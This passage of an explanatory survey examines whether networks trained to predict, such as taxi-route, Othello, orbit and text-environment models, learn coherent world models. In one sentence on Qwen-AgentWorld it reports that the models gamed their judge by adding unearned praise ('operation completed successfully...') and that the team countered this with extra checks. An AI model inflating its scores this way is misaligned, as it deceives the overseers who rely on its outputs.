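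Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used a much shorter task. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", a model has to predict the noun before it can choose "an" over "a". In instruction-tuned Qwen-3 models, they found internal features that represented "accountant" before the article appeared, and suppressing these features made "an" less likely. Only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" reliably. Smaller models mostly chose "a", the more common article. The base versions were slightly better than the tuned ones at choosing between "a" and "an", but much worse at choosing between "is" and "are" based on the answer to a simple sum.

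Hanna and Ameisen found forward planning in couplets but little sign of backward planning. When they switched the intended rhyme, the new second line led into the new rhyme no better than the old line had. This seems to conflict with Maar and colleagues' result, but the tests differ. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place, and its influence on the rhyme may have hidden a weaker influence from the words in between.

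Hanna and Ameisen offer a reason why pretraining might produce so little planning. During pretraining, a model's guesses do not change the text it sees next, so a model that wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant" never has to continue from that mistake. In reinforcement learning on its own output, it does. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this may add pressure to plan, which would partly support Sutton, but they did not test the idea.

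### Plans in networks trained to act

Networks trained by control develop plans of their own. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them back, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned the game by reinforcement learning, without being given a model of how moves change the board. They used linear probes to read, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The plan improved as the network did more computation before moving. The researchers could also make the agent follow a different route by writing that route into its activations.

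The Sokoban agent's plan is different in kind from a language model's plan for a rhyme. The agent has to account for where walls and boxes will be after each push, while the language model only has to arrange words that it will write itself. The agent's activations therefore carry information about the results of its actions, at least within Sokoban.

In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues found evidence of look-ahead in the network of the chess engine Leela, a result Ma and Rui cite as a precedent for their own work. Leela normally combines its network with a search, but here the network chose moves alone. In positions with a single best line of play, a probe could read Leela's own best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Disturbing the activations on the squares involved in later moves also made the network worse at choosing its current move.

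Leela is a less clear example of learning by control than the Sokoban agent, because its network, like AlphaGo Zero's, learns to predict the moves that a search selects. The search looks ahead, so looking ahead would help the network predict those moves.

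## Manhattan taxi rides: correct routes from a wrong map

Street maps make it easy to check whether a network's representation is coherent, because two routes to the same corner must leave a driver with the same options. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained networks to predict the turns of taxi rides on a graph of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The text of a ride gave the starting intersection, the destination and a list of compass directions. The networks never received a map. Vafa and colleagues built three sets of rides:

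- *Shortest paths* (2.9 million rides) joined the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides by the shortest route.
- *Noisy shortest paths* (31 million rides) added random delays to the streets, so that the best route between two points varied.
- *Random walks* (91 million rides) started anywhere and took random turns.

Each network produced valid routes for 96% to 99% of new pairs of start and destination. The shortest-path network found the true shortest route 97% of the time. Nearly 100% of the next turns the networks predicted were legal.

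### Why legal moves are weak evidence

Vafa and colleagues illustrate the weakness of that last figure with a version of Connect-4 in which each of the seven columns holds 1,000 discs. Two players drop discs into the columns until the board is full, and any column with space left is a legal move. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, still makes a legal move on more than 99% of possible boards because full columns are rare.

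Longer sequences expose such a program. If column 1 has three free spaces on one board and four on another, any single move is legal on both, but dropping four discs into column 1 is legal only on the second. Vafa and colleagues built two measures on this idea. Let L(s) be the set of continuations that a model accepts after a sequence s, where accepting a continuation means giving each of its tokens a probability above 0.01.

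- *Compression* compares two sequences, s₁ and s₂, that lead to the same state. The same continuations should then be acceptable, so L(s₁) should equal L(s₂). The researchers generated 30 continuations after one sequence and checked whether the model accepted all of them after the other.
- *Distinction* compares sequences that lead to different states. Let B be the set of shortest continuations that are legal after s₁ but not after s₂. Recall is the share of B that the model also accepts only after s₁:

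recall = |B ∩ (L(s₁) \ L(s₂))| / |B|.

Precision, by contrast, is the share of the model's distinguishing continuations that are actually legal after s₁ and illegal after s₂. The random Connect-4 program would pass every compression test because it treats all boards alike, but its recall is zero.

The taxi networks scored as follows, where a perfect map would score 1 on the last three rows:

| | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
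|---|---|---|---|
| Legal next turns | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |
| Compression precision | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each network's routes, adding a false street only when a route made no sense without one. Even the random-walk network's map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing above other streets. When the researchers put random errors into correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

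### One wrong turn

A driver with a correct map can recover from a detour. To test this, Vafa and colleagues sometimes replaced a network's chosen turn with a random legal one, always leaving a possible route to the destination. They ran the same kind of test on the two versions of Othello-GPT, one trained on championship games and the other on random games. The table shows the share of rides or games that remained valid at different rates of detour:

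| Training data | None | 1% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Taxi, noisy shortest paths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Taxi, random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |
| Othello, championship games | 100% | 66% | 5% | 1% |
| Othello, random games | 100% | 99% | 97% | 99% |

The shortest-path rides average about 38 turns. If 1% of turns are detours, about 68% of these rides contain no detour, which is almost exactly the share that remained valid. A single detour was therefore usually enough to make a ride invalid.

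The Othello networks differed just as much in coherence. The network trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression and 0.27 on distinction recall, while the one trained on random games scored 0.98 and 1.00.

### A good map and a lost driver

Vafa and colleagues concluded that none of the taxi networks had recovered the street map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the same networks' activations and disagreed about the one trained on random walks. By comparing its activations with the average for each intersection, they could identify the taxi's position at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections. The activations also contained information about transitions. Probes predicted where each legal move would lead with 89.2% accuracy at intersections left out of the probes' training.

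The network also uses its map. In one test, Beckmann and colleagues changed the encoded position to a different intersection one move from the destination. The network then chose the correct move for the new position in 93% of cases, compared with none before the edit.

The network's mistakes come mainly from confusing one intersection with another. It stores more than 4,500 intersections as overlapping patterns of activity, so when the signal for the true position weakens, the pattern for another intersection can take over. The next turn may then be legal there but not at the true position. More than half of the illegal turns occurred after at least 60 moves with at least 20 still to go, a situation that made up 5.4% of the test and only 0.1% of rides like those in training. Strengthening the signal for the true position raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%.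 These mistakes are systematic, which may be why they distorted the reconstructed map more than random errors did.

The compression score of 0.50 also makes the random-walk network look worse than it is. Thirty continuations of 85 moves contain 2,550 predictions, and the network fails the whole test if it rejects a single move. A network that accepted each move independently with a probability of 99.95% would pass only 28% of the time. When Beckmann and colleagues kept pairs of routes fixed and changed only the destination, the score fell from 0.98 for destinations up to four moves away to 0.17 for those more than 60 moves away, although the network's activations almost always gave the correct starting position for both routes.

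The shortest-path network lacks a good map. The method that worked for 99.6% of intersections in the random-walk network worked for only 12.7% here, and probes correctly identified where a move would lead only 23.5% of the time. A trained probe identified the current position about 92% of the time, but editing the represented position along the directions this probe used produced the intended move only about a fifth of the time. The network also contains a signal for the direction of the destination, and changing that signal redirects the taxi. Its excellent routes therefore probably depend on this signal and on stretches of road seen in training.

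### Why aimless driving reveals more streets

If an intersection has exits to the north, east and south, and the destination is to the east, shortest-path rides from there always go east. A network that predicts "east" with certainty has a loss of zero, whether or not its activations contain anything about the northern street. The loss therefore doesn't distinguish between a street that good drivers avoid and one that doesn't exist.

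On a random walk far from its destination, the three exits from an intersection are about equally likely. A network that gives each exit a probability of 1/3 has a loss of 1.10. A network that adds a nonexistent western street and gives each of the four exits 1/4 has a loss of 1.39. Training on random walks therefore penalizes the network for mistakes about which streets exist, and it also covers places that an efficient driver would never visit.

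The comparison is imperfect because the random-walk network had about 17 times as many parameters as the shortest-path network and trained on about 40 times as much text. The noisy shortest-path network is a better comparison because it was as large as the random-walk network and processed more text, counting repeated passes. It still scored only 0.05 on compression, though it saw a third as many different rides as the random-walk network.

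Random walks covered the map better, but the network trained on them took less direct routes. On trips of 10 to 25 moves, its successful routes averaged 3.7 times the shortest distance, because it had learned to wander. Beckmann and colleagues found a single direction in its activations that controls this wandering. Pushing against that direction cut the average to 1.26 times, while the share of rides that reached the destination fell from 95% to 89%. The network already had the knowledge needed for fairly direct routes, although its training had never rewarded taking them.

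Records of skilled people resemble the shortest-path rides. A surgeon's operating notes rarely show what would happen after a cut that no competent surgeon makes, and an experienced engineer's finished design leaves out the versions that would have failed. Ordinary text is less one-sided because it also describes beginners' errors, failed experiments and accidents.

In chess, purposeful games seemed to teach the rules better than random ones, which limits how far this lesson extends. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) tested 24 chess networks by playing legal moves chosen to provoke an illegal reply, and none was fully reliable. With ordinary next-token training, the strongest attack succeeded in 97% of games against a network trained on 10 million random games, but in fewer than 40% against one trained on 16 million human games.

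Part of that advantage came from staying near positions like those in the training data. When the games began with 60 random moves, the attack on the network trained on human games succeeded 86% of the time. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that this network's preference for good moves normally steers play back toward familiar positions. It can do this because it chooses half the moves. In the taxi test, the shortest-path network had a similar chance to return to familiar streets after a detour, but it usually failed.

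### Changing what the network predicts

A different training objective might produce a better map from the same rides. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, add a second task to next-token prediction. A small extra network p takes the main network's final internal state hₜ and the next token xₜ₊₁, and predicts the main network's next internal state:

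ĥₜ₊₁ = p(hₜ, xₜ₊₁).

This has the same form as the predictor in LeCun's JEPA, with a token in place of an action. The extra network has no access to earlier turns, so hₜ has to summarise everything in the route so far that matters for what comes next. Ordinary next-token training does not require this, because a transformer can attend to every earlier token at each step. The extra network is needed only during training.

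On the random-walk rides, the added task raised compression from 0.65 to 0.71. With random detours at 75% of turns, it raised the share of valid routes from 85% to 95%. But the ordinary network in this comparison, trained on six passes through the data, had already improved on the 2024 network, which was trained on one pass and scored 0.50 on compression and 74% on detours. Training to predict several tokens ahead also reached 95% on detours, but didn't improve compression.

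When Beckmann and colleagues measured the same two networks with the original test software, compression rose only from 0.52 to 0.56. Their probes showed a clearer benefit, as accuracy in reading where a move would lead rose from 82% to 95% and the network lost track of its location less than half as often. Predicting its own next state therefore seems to help a network learn transitions. But Teoh and colleagues used only random walks, so their results do not show whether the method could recover a map from efficient rides.

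Balogh and Jelasity also trained chess networks to report the position of every piece, but this had a negligible effect on how often the attacks succeeded. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) changes the training data as well as the objective, including some routes that go around a blocked point and others that recover from a wrong turn at the start. These routes provide examples that efficient rides leave out, much as Pomerleau's shifted images did for ALVINN, but generating them requires already having the map.

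### Consistency in language models

The neural networks in the taxi study were small and trained only on directions. Manhattan's streets can also be described as a finite set of states with fixed rules, and Vafa and colleagues acknowledge this restriction as the main limitation of their work. Nobody can list every possible state of a patient or a company, or therefore compute exactly which continuations a model should accept after two different case histories.

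Vafa and colleagues tested language models on a problem small enough for such a list, in which three people sit in three seats. GPT-4 always solved the puzzle when the clues allowed only one arrangement. The researchers then gave the models two different sets of clues that allowed the same arrangements and asked whether a further statement was consistent with each set. GPT-4 scored 0.21 on compression, and the best of the eight models, Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters, scored 0.53. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

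*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested the consistency of 18 more recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting objects in a picture or following a simple rule. The questions come in groups of four that require the same skill but differ in details. The strictest score is the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it attempts each question in a group four times.

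The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right but averaged 86% on the strict score, which requires all 16 answers to a question to be right. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on single attempts and 92.4% on the strict score. Its errors recurred on the same few questions. If they had fallen at random, its strict score would have been about 70%.

Among the 12 best models, failing one question only weakly predicted failing the others in its group. Kelly and colleagues infer that the models usually have the skill but do not apply it reliably. This resembles the random-walk network's trouble with a map it had learned. Other errors look more like those of the shortest-path network. In about 8% of wrong answers, a model either gave the solution to the well-known version of a puzzle when a detail had been changed, or accepted a false premise.

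However, the exam does not test world models. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, which the taxi experiments do not address. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that some earlier model had got wrong, so the scores understate consistency on everyday questions. People answered the original question in each group correctly 91% of the time on a single attempt.

Extra reasoning before the answer made models much more consistent on text and symbols. The strict score of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on mathematical and rule-following questions rose from 55% at low effort to 98% at high effort, but its score on visual questions rose only from 67% to 70%. A model can therefore give inconsistent answers when it responds quickly and still be able to work out the right one.

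## Planetary orbits: predicting motion without Newton's law

A street map consists of thousands of separate facts, but all planetary orbits follow from one short law. In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus, which was enough to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between planet and Sun,

F = G m₁m₂/r²,

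where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also covers cases that Kepler's ellipses don't, such as what happens to an orbit when a spacecraft fires its engine. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits gets as far as Newton.

### Accurate positions, meaningless forces

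The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at intervals of a week or six months, producing 20 billion tokens. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each position from the earlier ones. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Repeating a planet's last position would also give a high R², but the transformer's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that method's, and roughly 1,000 times smaller when it predicted 100 steps ahead.

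Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network (trained it a little further on a new task) to output forces. They first gave it the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our solar system. It predicted the forces at the other points poorly, in both size and direction.

In a larger test, the network predicted only the size of the force, across 10,000 solar systems. A planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit, so positions alone don't determine the force. The researchers therefore included the true force at two moments of every test orbit. Given those values, the force at other points depends only on distance. If it is 4 units at one point, it is 1 unit at twice the distance from the star. The researchers took five random samples of the network's predictions and used a program to search for the formula that best reproduced each sample.

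| Sample | Best formula for the force |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas do not contain the distance. When a simple method was given the same examples plus the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law in its answers all five times, so neither the examples nor the search was at fault.

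Vafa and colleagues write that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from one fine-tuned network, and a formula search returns some formula for any set of numbers. A more cautious reading is that no short formula describes the network's answers. On either reading, the network could predict orbits very accurately without being able to use the law that produced them.

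### The inductive bias probe

Forces might have been an unrepresentative task, so Vafa and colleagues also designed a general test. Any learner has to guess about cases its training data leave open, and its inductive bias is the way it tends to guess. If a network has learned the true state of a system, its guesses should depend on that state.

The simplest of their examples is a walker on a line of five positions, starting at position 1. The sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2. A network first learns to predict the next move in many such sequences, and the probe then works as follows:

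1. Label each position 0 or 1 at random, which creates a task that depends only on the state.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 sequences with their labels.
3. Have that copy label new sequences.
4. Repeat this for 100 random tasks, starting from the original network each time.
5. Compare the labels of pairs of sequences across all the copies.

Let m_D(x) be the label that the copy fine-tuned on task D gives to sequence x. The probe produces two scores:

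respecting state = P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | x and x′ end in the same state),

distinguishing state = 1 − P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | x and x′ end in different states).

The researchers rescale both scores so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. Both are necessary, as compression and distinction were in the taxi tests. The probe doesn't check whether labels are correct, because a state missing from the 100 examples has no correct label.

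On the five-position line, a transformer scored 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it. An LSTM, an older design that has to carry a running summary from one token to the next, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

In the orbit experiments, states vary continuously, and the random tasks were linear functions of the state. The network was compared with a method that received the true state. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

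### Boards that allow the same moves

The results for Othello are harder to reconcile with the earlier evidence that Othello-GPT represents and uses the board. On openings of up to ten moves, a transformer pretrained on 20 million games to predict moves scored 0.70 for respecting the board and 0.62 for distinguishing boards. The same design without pretraining scored 0.71 and 0.84, so pretraining did not help by this measure.

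Vafa and colleagues found that the pretrained transformer was better at telling two different boards apart when they allowed different legal moves (a score of 0.63) than when they allowed the same ones (0.46). The four other network designs they tested showed the same pattern. When they fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, the predicted board often had discs of the wrong colour but allowed exactly the right set of legal moves.

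Next-token training rewards this. Suppose two boards differ in several discs but allow the same five moves, and the recorded players choose among legal moves at random. The best prediction for either board gives each move a probability of 1/5, for a loss of 1.61. A network that treats the two boards as one has the same loss. The difference may matter a few moves later, but a transformer can look back over the whole game then.

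The probe's score for distinguishing boards may be too harsh, since a network that read the board perfectly might still give the same label to two boards that differ by one disc. The score for respecting state doesn't have this problem, because identical boards should always get identical labels.

Pretraining did help with more natural questions about the board. When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to identify which colour had more discs, the transformer was right 95.6% of the time with pretraining and 75.4% without it. This supports Andreas's view of pretraining as preparation for later learning. The network had information about the board that was useful for a new task, even though it did not rely on the board when guessing from 100 arbitrary labels.

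### From ellipses to forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the failure on orbits partly to how Vafa and colleagues turned positions into tokens. Vafa and colleagues divided each axis into 7,000 bins, each about 2 million kilometres wide, and treated every bin as a separate word. The network therefore starts training with no information about which bins are close together and has to learn this from the data.

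The original network had learned the bins' locations only roughly. When Liu and colleagues examined it, the best linear readout of a bin's location had an R² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. Without a way to measure distance, a network cannot compute the 1/r² term in Newton's law. In their smaller experiments with sine waves, a network with twice as many bins needed about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map.

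The obvious remedy is to give the network the coordinates as plain numbers, but Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues attribute this to small errors that build up once the network predicts from its own outputs, until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. They added random noise to the past positions during training so that the network learned to predict from slightly wrong positions, much as ALVINN learned from shifted images. With a suitable amount of noise, plain coordinates worked better than bins at every training set size they tried.

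The improved network's method still resembled Kepler's more than Newton's. When the network was given the last 100 positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse from its activations with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with an R² of only about 0.9. When Liu and colleagues limited its input to the last two positions, the R² rose to about 0.999 for the force and fell to about 0.9 for the ellipse.

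A standard approximation shows why two positions can be enough. Over a short interval Δt, a planet's position x changes according to

x(t + Δt) ≈ 2x(t) − x(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²,

where a is its acceleration. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the pull of the sun. A network that sees 100 positions can extend the curve they trace. One that sees two has no long curve to extend, so it needs something equivalent to a.

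This supports part of the case for prediction, because a general-purpose transformer can come to represent forces when trained only to predict positions, and none of the changes that Liu and colleagues made refers to gravity. But the network that saw more past positions predicted better than the one that represented forces, especially many steps ahead, because a curve fitted through many points is less sensitive to noise. An engineer who kept the best predictor would have kept the network that fitted ellipses, which counts against Sutskever's argument because that network was further from the physical law.

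Liu and colleagues chose a history of two positions because they already knew that Newton's mechanics needs no more than that. Someone studying an unfamiliar system could try several history lengths, but would then have to recognise which network had found the law. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a probe can find only quantities that the researcher already knows to look for.

The remedy also depends on simplifying the problem so that every planet orbits a star of the same mass. In the original experiment, the stars ranged from half to five times the mass of our sun. Two positions give a planet's velocity but not its acceleration, so working out the pull of a star of unknown mass takes at least three.

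An ellipse correctly describes the orbit of an undisturbed planet, but a force law is more useful for predicting the effects of an intervention. After a spacecraft fires its engine, its old ellipse is wrong, while a force law can still give the new path from the new position and velocity. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that had learned the force law would cope better with situations unlike its training data.

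### Laws that the text already states

The orbit network would have had to discover Newton's law, whereas a language model's training text states it many times. The language model only has to recognise when the law applies and carry out the calculation, but it can fail at either step.

Vafa and colleagues tested this on three 2025 models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, the prompt listed 450 positions of a planet relative to its sun, gave an "outcome" for ten of them, and asked for the rest. Each outcome was the size of the gravitational force, but the prompt did not say so. In the published example, multiplying the outcome by the squared distance gives about 0.0212 at both known points shown, so anyone who suspected an inverse-square law could calculate that the last outcome on the list is about 0.0000323. Most of the models' answers were poor. All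 three models could surely have stated Newton's law, so they probably failed to recognise that it applied, although the test was too small to rule out other causes.

Current models do far better when the problem specifies the physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them, at an average cost of less than $3. The researchers initially marked several more of its answers wrong, but the experts checked and found the errors in their own solutions.

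These problems extend known results with known techniques. One concerns a black hole in four-dimensional spacetime, and the closest published paper covers the five-dimensional case. GPT-6 Astra adapted the equations correctly, while two weaker models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.3, used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged. So the benchmark tests more than recall, but recall contributes a great deal. Without web search, Astra still solved 46 problems, including some that depend on formulas from specialist papers. Chandra and colleagues conclude that leading models have memorised large parts of the physics literature.

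The one problem that no model solved reversed the task, requiring models to find an equation that would produce a given curve. This fits the contrast between applying a law and finding one, but a single problem is weak evidence. This one was also arguably unfair, because the intended solution stretched the meaning of "differential equation" to include fractional derivatives and a time delay.

A correct answer also does not guarantee a sound derivation. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that the strongest models score above 95% on 75 problems in quantum field theory, but that models sometimes reach the correct result through reasoning that does not support it.

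### Laws that nobody has written down

Real laws make poor tests of discovery because their standard conclusions appear repeatedly in the training text, as *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) points out. Several groups have therefore invented laws to use instead.

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tests models in 22 simulated worlds with features such as invisible particles or a force that periodically reverses. A model places test particles, observes their paths, then submits a written explanation and a program that predicts motion. It passes only if both are good. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26% of the worlds on a single attempt and half within five attempts. GPT-5.5 predicted the paths more accurately but passed 36% within five attempts.

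The two models' average explanation scores were nearly equal, at 0.61 and 0.59, so the clearer evidence is how the scores changed with more experiments. GPT-5.5's explanations stopped improving after four rounds, while its predictions kept improving. Wiemann and colleagues suggest that it settled on a law early and then adjusted the numbers in it.

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) shows that fitting the data better than a reference solution is neither necessary nor sufficient for recovering the hidden law. GPT-5.5 fitted the record of atmospheric carbon dioxide better than the reference did, but recovered only the trend in the law. It recovered the whole law for the bending of light in a material, but fitted the data worse than the reference did.

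In the tests above, the model knows that there is a law to find. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) put 12 models in a simulated room of balls and boxes and told them only to explore. Each of 14 versions of the room changed one physical law. In one, a force drives the red ball north, and pushing or throwing any object switches the force off for a while. A discovery counted only if the final report stated the law correctly, including when it applies, and the model's own experiments supported every claim.

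GPT-6 Astra made a discovery in 16.7% of its runs, and the other 11 models made none. When Yang and colleagues told Astra that laws might be altered and gave it a clue about each room, its discovery rate rose to 28.6%.

The gap between 16.7% here and 98% on *TheoPhysEval* exaggerates the difference between discovering and calculating, because the standard for a discovery was strict. Astra's experiments supported the claims in nearly all its reports, but most of the reports failed because they were incomplete. In one room it showed that two red balls attract each other, but not how the attraction depends on distance or whether it affects other red balls. Raising the limit from 100 turns to 500 did not help; Astra still stopped after about 40, sometimes with questions unanswered.

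## Text environments: language models that predict what an action will do

An agent can often manage without a general law if it knows what its next action will change, such as which page a click will open. This knowledge is a transition model, or a "world model" in the stronger sense. Researchers can test for it directly in text environments by describing a state and an action to a language model, asking for the next state, and comparing the answer with what the environment returns.

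### GPT-4 in place of a game engine

Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, tested whether GPT-4 could predict what an action will do in 31 text games about everyday science. Each game state listed every object and its properties, and in most versions the prompt explained the game's rules. The researchers separated the direct effects of an action from changes that follow without the player doing anything more. When a player turns on a tap with a cup beneath it, the tap turning on is a direct effect, and the cup filling is a change of the second kind.

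| Cases in which something changed | Best accuracy with rules | Best accuracy without rules |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of the action | 77.1% | 70.8% |
| Change made by the environment | 49.7% | 24.4% |
| Whole step at once | 59.9% | 54.1% |

Wang and colleagues did not train GPT-4 on the games, so its answers drew on its earlier training, mostly on text, and on the prompt. Giving it the rules doubled its accuracy on changes made by the environment. This is partly to be expected, because a game's designer can set details, such as how fast a bath cools, that appear in no other text. But its errors also clustered in cases that needed arithmetic, common sense or science. On the five games where GPT-4 did worst, four of the researchers got 80% right and GPT-4 got 49%. The researchers had chosen the cases so that GPT-4 would fail about half, which exaggerates the human lead.

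GPT-4 received the true state before every prediction. Wang and colleagues calculate that if it had continued from its own predictions, its chance of being right after ten steps would have been 0.599¹⁰, or less than 1%. The calculation has the same form as LeCun's and also assumes that no error can be repaired.

A model's overall accuracy can hide weakness at predicting changes. *RLVR-World* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model of only 1.5 billion parameters on the same games, rewarding correct predictions. The model rivalled GPT-4's overall accuracy of 65%, but most of its improvement came from cases where nothing changed. In cases where something changed, it remained less accurate than GPT-4, which scored 52%.

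### Training on records of play

*From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares prompted models with fine-tuned ones in five environments: household chores (ALFWorld), a school science laboratory (SciWorld), text adventures (TextWorld), a shopping site (WebShop) and calls to online software services (StableToolBench). GPT-4o played tens of thousands of games in the first four, including many that it lost. The researchers then fine-tuned two base models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict the environment's reply to each action. The training records are passive data, but unlike most text they list every action with its result.

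| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 65% | 77% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld | 57% | 73% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld | 18% | 49% | 71% |
| WebShop | 59% | 57% | 79% |
| StableToolBench | 0% | 0% | 49% |

A prediction counted only if it matched the real reply exactly, so the table understates what the prompted models knew. GPT-5's score on TextWorld rose from 9% to 44% when it was given three examples, which can hardly teach how a game works but do show the wording of its replies. The near-perfect scores on ALFWorld and SciWorld also depended on giving the models a full description of the starting state, including what was inside closed cupboards. Both fine-tuned models had already been pretrained on text, so the results do not show how well a network could have learned from the records alone.

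To test longer sequences, Li and colleagues had an agent carry out a whole task inside the fine-tuned model, then replayed its actions in the real environment. They divided the replays' success rate by the agent's success rate when it worked directly in the real environment. For the Qwen model, this ratio averaged 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.91 in SciWorld, 0.92 in TextWorld and 0.67 in WebShop. At 79% accuracy per step, only about 10% of ten-step shopping sessions would be free of errors, so many of the errors cannot have mattered to the task. The main difficulty in WebShop was that the model had to invent search results for a catalogue it did not have. When the session began with real search results, the ratio for GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

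The ratio also depended on which agent was acting. Predictions were worse for weak agents, which do things that GPT-4o seldom did. Li and colleagues trained one SciWorld model on 4,000 of GPT-4o's games and another on 1,000 games from each of four agents. With the second model, the ratio rose from 0.49 to 0.81 for GPT-4o-mini, which supplied none of the games, but fell from 0.87 to 0.75 for Claude. Adding variety can therefore lower the ratio for some agents when the total number of games is fixed. The taxi networks showed the same dependence more clearly, since the one trained on efficient rides learned little about streets that good drivers avoid.

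Failed actions are useful for the same reason. Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025), in *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, trained small transformers on sequences of random actions in simple planning problems, with labels marking the sequences that contained an impossible action. The networks had no text pretraining and were never given a state. The researchers extracted from the networks an explicit list of what each action requires and what it changes, and ordinary planning software used the list to reach new goals from new starting positions. An ordinary transformer failed on sequences longer than those it was trained on, but a list extracted from a network trained on short sequences also worked on long ones. Predicting sequences can therefore produce a transition model good enough for planning, at least when the world has a few exact rules and the records include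 mistakes.

### Simulating terminals, phones and search engines

The Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba extended the approach to the software that agents use for work. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes two models, with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters, that predict the replies of a computer terminal, a search engine, programming tools, other software services, Android phones, websites and desktop systems. They receive screens as structured text, without images. Training drew on more than 10 million records of interaction and had three stages:

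1. *Next-token prediction.* The models learned to predict environments' replies, along with specialist texts on subjects such as law and medicine. The team added these texts because records of clicks and commands do not contain the facts needed to imitate, say, a hospital's information system.
2. *Reasoning.* About 7,000 examples taught the models to reason in writing before predicting.
3. *Reinforcement learning.* Another language model compared each predicted reply with the real one and scored it. The models learned to inflate their scores by adding praise such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", so the team added automatic checks and tightened the judge's instructions.

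On 2,170 test cases from real environments, this training raised the larger model's score from 54.7 to 58.7 out of 100 and the smaller one's from 47.7 to 56.4. The scores are a judge's ratings, not percentages of correct predictions. GPT-5.4 scored 58.3 without this training. Most of the larger model's ability therefore seems to come from general language-model training, though that includes reinforcement learning as well as learning from text. All the models did worst at imitating a search engine, where the best score was 37.8, because a search engine's replies depend on facts about a changing web.

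The team also applied the third stage to an earlier Qwen model, using only terminal sessions. Its score on terminals rose by 14.2 points, but its scores also rose by 11.8 on search and 11.5 on programming tools. The gains appeared within the first ten training steps. Terminal sessions contain little about search engines, so the model most likely already had the knowledge from text and learned to use it to predict what happens next.

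The team also used the larger model to simulate environments for training other agents. The results depended on how much of the hidden state the model was given. When it improvised the replies of software services, the agents' score on a test of real tools fell from 32.4% to 31.5%. When the researchers also supplied the hidden state and specified which errors to introduce, the agents reached 36.1%. Search agents trained in invented worlds, where remembered facts are no use, scored 50.3 on a test of real web research, compared with 45.6 for agents trained with a live search engine. This advantage came partly from the design of the exercise and not only from accurate prediction, because the researchers had told the simulator to withhold full answers from its search results, which forced the agents to open pages.

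### Choosing among three clicks

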